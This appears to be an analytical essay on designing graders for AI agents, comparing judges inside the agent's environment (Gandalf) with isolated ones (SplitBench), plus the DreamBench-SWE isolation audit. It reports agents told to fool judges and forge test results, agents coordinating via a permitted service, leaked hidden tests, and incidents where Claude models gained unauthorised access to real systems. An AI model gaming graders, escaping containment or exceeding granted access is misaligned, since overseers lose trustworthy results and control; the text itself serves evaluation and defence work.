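Gandalf tied with Archipelago in one comparison and clearly beat it in two others, but I'm not sure either win shows the value of being inside the environment. Gandalf led by 0.892 to 0.765 on the banking tasks with GPT-5.4, and by 0.955 to 0.842 on OpenClaw with Gemini 3 Flash. On the banking tasks, Archipelago had scored 0.852 with Gemini 3 Flash using the same extracted text. It did worse with GPT-5.4 mainly because that model rejected about 238 more criteria that the bankers had accepted. The OpenClaw result better supports the case for access, but AutoRubric scored 0.934 there from the transcript alone. The OpenClaw data also aren't public, so outsiders can't check why Archipelago failed.

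A test by Sanayei and colleagues suggests the OpenClaw gap may not be general. They compared the graders on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 personal-assistant runs, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Gandalf and Archipelago both scored 0.92, and Sauron, their own grader, scored 0.96. A judge that compared snapshots from before and after the run did as well as one that could explore the final state, although the snapshot judge cost over five times as much. Perhaps these snapshots recorded the applications' data more fully than the OpenClaw ones did. Sanayei and colleagues have an interest in Sauron scoring highest, but I can't see that they have any interest in the other two graders tying.

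### What the environment's own tools added

The most direct evidence on shared access comes from an experiment in which Dücker and colleagues switched off the environment's data tools. They also ran Gandalf with and without the banking guidance. Gemini 3 Flash graded 16 criteria per session throughout, so the scores are slightly higher than in the main test.

| F1 on unmet criteria | With guidance | Without guidance |
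|---|---|---|
| With the environment's data tools | 0.877 | 0.881 |
| Without them | 0.873 | 0.877 |

The tools added 0.004 to F1 on average, and the interval includes zero. Guidance didn't measurably change F1 either, but it made the judge stricter, so it caught more faults and raised more false alarms.

The experiment therefore measures how much a judge that already has the files gains from using the same services as the agent, and on these tasks it gains almost nothing. Dücker and colleagues expect the tools to matter more when the criteria don't spell out the source data. That seems right, since a judge would need market data to check a criterion that says only "uses the correct market value".

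A comparison with Rewardkit, Harbor's grading package, supports the same conclusion. A Rewardkit judge using GPT-5.4-Mini scored 0.885 with its default view of the workspace and 0.884 when it was also given the task instruction, the transcript, the data tools and the guidance. Gandalf scored 0.883 with the same model and inputs. Both graders are agents that open the original files and choose their own checks, which probably accounts for most of their accuracy.

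### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

The 98.7% for separation and the 0.864 for access measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly.

| | SplitBench | Gandalf |
|---|---|---|
| Work graded | Code and files with testable results | Spreadsheets, slides, reports and personal-assistant tasks |
| Agents | Ordinary agents, and an agent told to cheat | Ordinary agents |
| Standard of comparison | The original grader's verdict | The verdicts of human experts |
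| Not tested | Criteria that need judgement, attacks on the isolation | Agents trying to fool the judge |

SplitBench's agreement figure shows that a program gives the same verdict after a move, but shows little about whether that verdict was right. Gandalf's figure shows how well a language model reproduces the judgement of bankers who themselves disagreed on 8% of the criteria. Neither study tests the other's main claim, so supporters of separation and supporters of access can both accept that Gandalf reads spreadsheets well and that SplitBench stops forged test results.

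A comparison would need to change only where the judge works. A judge with the same model and prompt would grade each run twice, once inside the agent's environment with read-only access and once in a fresh copy that holds the exported files and the services' own records. Half of the runs would come from ordinary agents and half from agents told to fool the judge. Experts who didn't know which kind of agent produced each run would supply the correct verdicts.

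The results should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected work separately, because F1 can hide a large change in the kind of error. When Dücker and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1 Sol in the judge Gandalf, its F1 moved from 0.864 to 0.849, a difference that could be chance. But the judge wrongly accepted 92 fewer criteria and wrongly rejected 155 more, which makes it better if the main concern is cheating but worse if the concern is failing good work.

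With both halves measured, an evaluator could work out when separation pays. Let $e$ be the extra share of ordinary runs that the separate judge gets wrong, $g$ the share of attacked runs on which separation prevents a false pass, and $q$ the share of runs in which the agent attacks the grading. If every error counts equally, separation reduces the total when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,e, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{e}{e+g}$$

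Suppose separation spoils 1% of ordinary verdicts and prevents half of the false passes. It then prevents more wrong verdicts than it causes once more than about 2% of runs involve an attack on the grading. Looking up answers online doesn't count towards that share, because moving the judge doesn't prevent it. For coding tasks $e$, the share of ordinary verdicts that separation spoils, appears to be close to zero, so separation is fairly easy to justify there. For office work nobody knows $e$, and the two camps disagree largely about its size.

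The sample would have to be larger than Gandalf's 24 tasks, which gave an interval about 0.04 wide around the difference from Archipelago. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many tasks, or nearly all of the 100 in BankerToolBench.

### Services that the agent may use

Moving the grader also doesn't restrict what an agent does inside a service it is allowed to use. Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents built a message board on a service that OpenAI had opened to them for installing software.

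SplitBench doesn't fully prevent such misuse either, as Houlamy and colleagues concede. Their proxy checks which service an agent connects to, but not whether the task requires what the agent does there. If the tram agent may visit the city's archive, the proxy can't tell whether it is reading the council's minutes or posting a comment that a later agent will find. The agent might also attack the service itself.

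A model provider's interface often offers file storage as well as the model, and runs that share an account could leave files there for one another. SplitBench reduces this risk with a relay that, by default, forwards only requests to the model. For other services, Houlamy and colleagues suggest a proxy that approves individual requests, as ceLLMate does for agents that use a browser. Such a proxy would have to decrypt the agent's traffic, which would make a trusted component more complicated and more attractive to attack. Permitting fewer services is simpler but makes tests less realistic, a problem CAISI encountered with its security tests.

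### Checking that the separation exists

All of this assumes that the boundaries are where the evaluator thinks they are. Singh (2026) found that this was not true of his benchmark, *DreamBench-SWE*, which tests whether software agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions. In a typical task, a reviewer tells the agent in the first or second session to use an arbitrary marker in future exports. In the third session, the agent passes a hidden test only if it reproduces the marker exactly. The prompt doesn't mention the marker, so an agent without memory should fail unless it can read the hidden test.

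An audit of the first run showed that agents could read files outside their task directory. A second model, which worked on the agent's stored memories between sessions, could run from the top directory of the benchmark's repository. Both could reach the hidden tests and reference solutions. Singh doesn't say that any agent used them, but he stopped treating that run as evidence and rebuilt the isolation.

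In the new version, each agent works in a container that holds its task files and login credentials for the model, but no benchmark files. If the container isn't available, the run records an isolation failure instead of continuing without protection. If the harness silently switched to an open environment, the resulting scores would look like all the others. Singh also planted a canary outside the container and confirmed that neither the agent nor the memory model could reach it, while both could still do their work. All three such tests passed.

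The scores of agents with no memory offer a further check for leaks, though Singh doesn't use them this way. These agents passed 21 of 180 attempts in the main run. Eighteen of those passes came from two categories in which they passed every time, so those categories evidently don't require memory, and Singh rightly discounts them. In the remaining categories, the agents passed 3 of 162 attempts. One would expect more passes if the answers had still been easy to find on disk. Running a baseline that ought to fail is an easy way to test for leaks and to find weak tasks.

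Singh claims to have isolated the files but not the network. The container needs a connection to reach the hosted model, and only an instruction in the prompt forbids the agent from making other network calls. He also warns that the answers are still on the host machine, so a later change to the container's settings could expose them again. The audit covers only the set-up he ran, so anyone who changes that set-up has to repeat the tests.

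Misconfigured boundaries have caused security incidents as well as spoiled scores. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents because a mistake in a third-party evaluation environment had left them with internet access. The models were intentionally tested without their cyber safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic's response includes new rules for outside testers and changes to containment and monitoring. Anthropic also plans an independent review with METR.

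A check like Singh's, run from inside the environment before any model starts, would probably have revealed the open connection. It would not have helped in another incident Anthropic describes, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model used it for a series of unauthorised actions.
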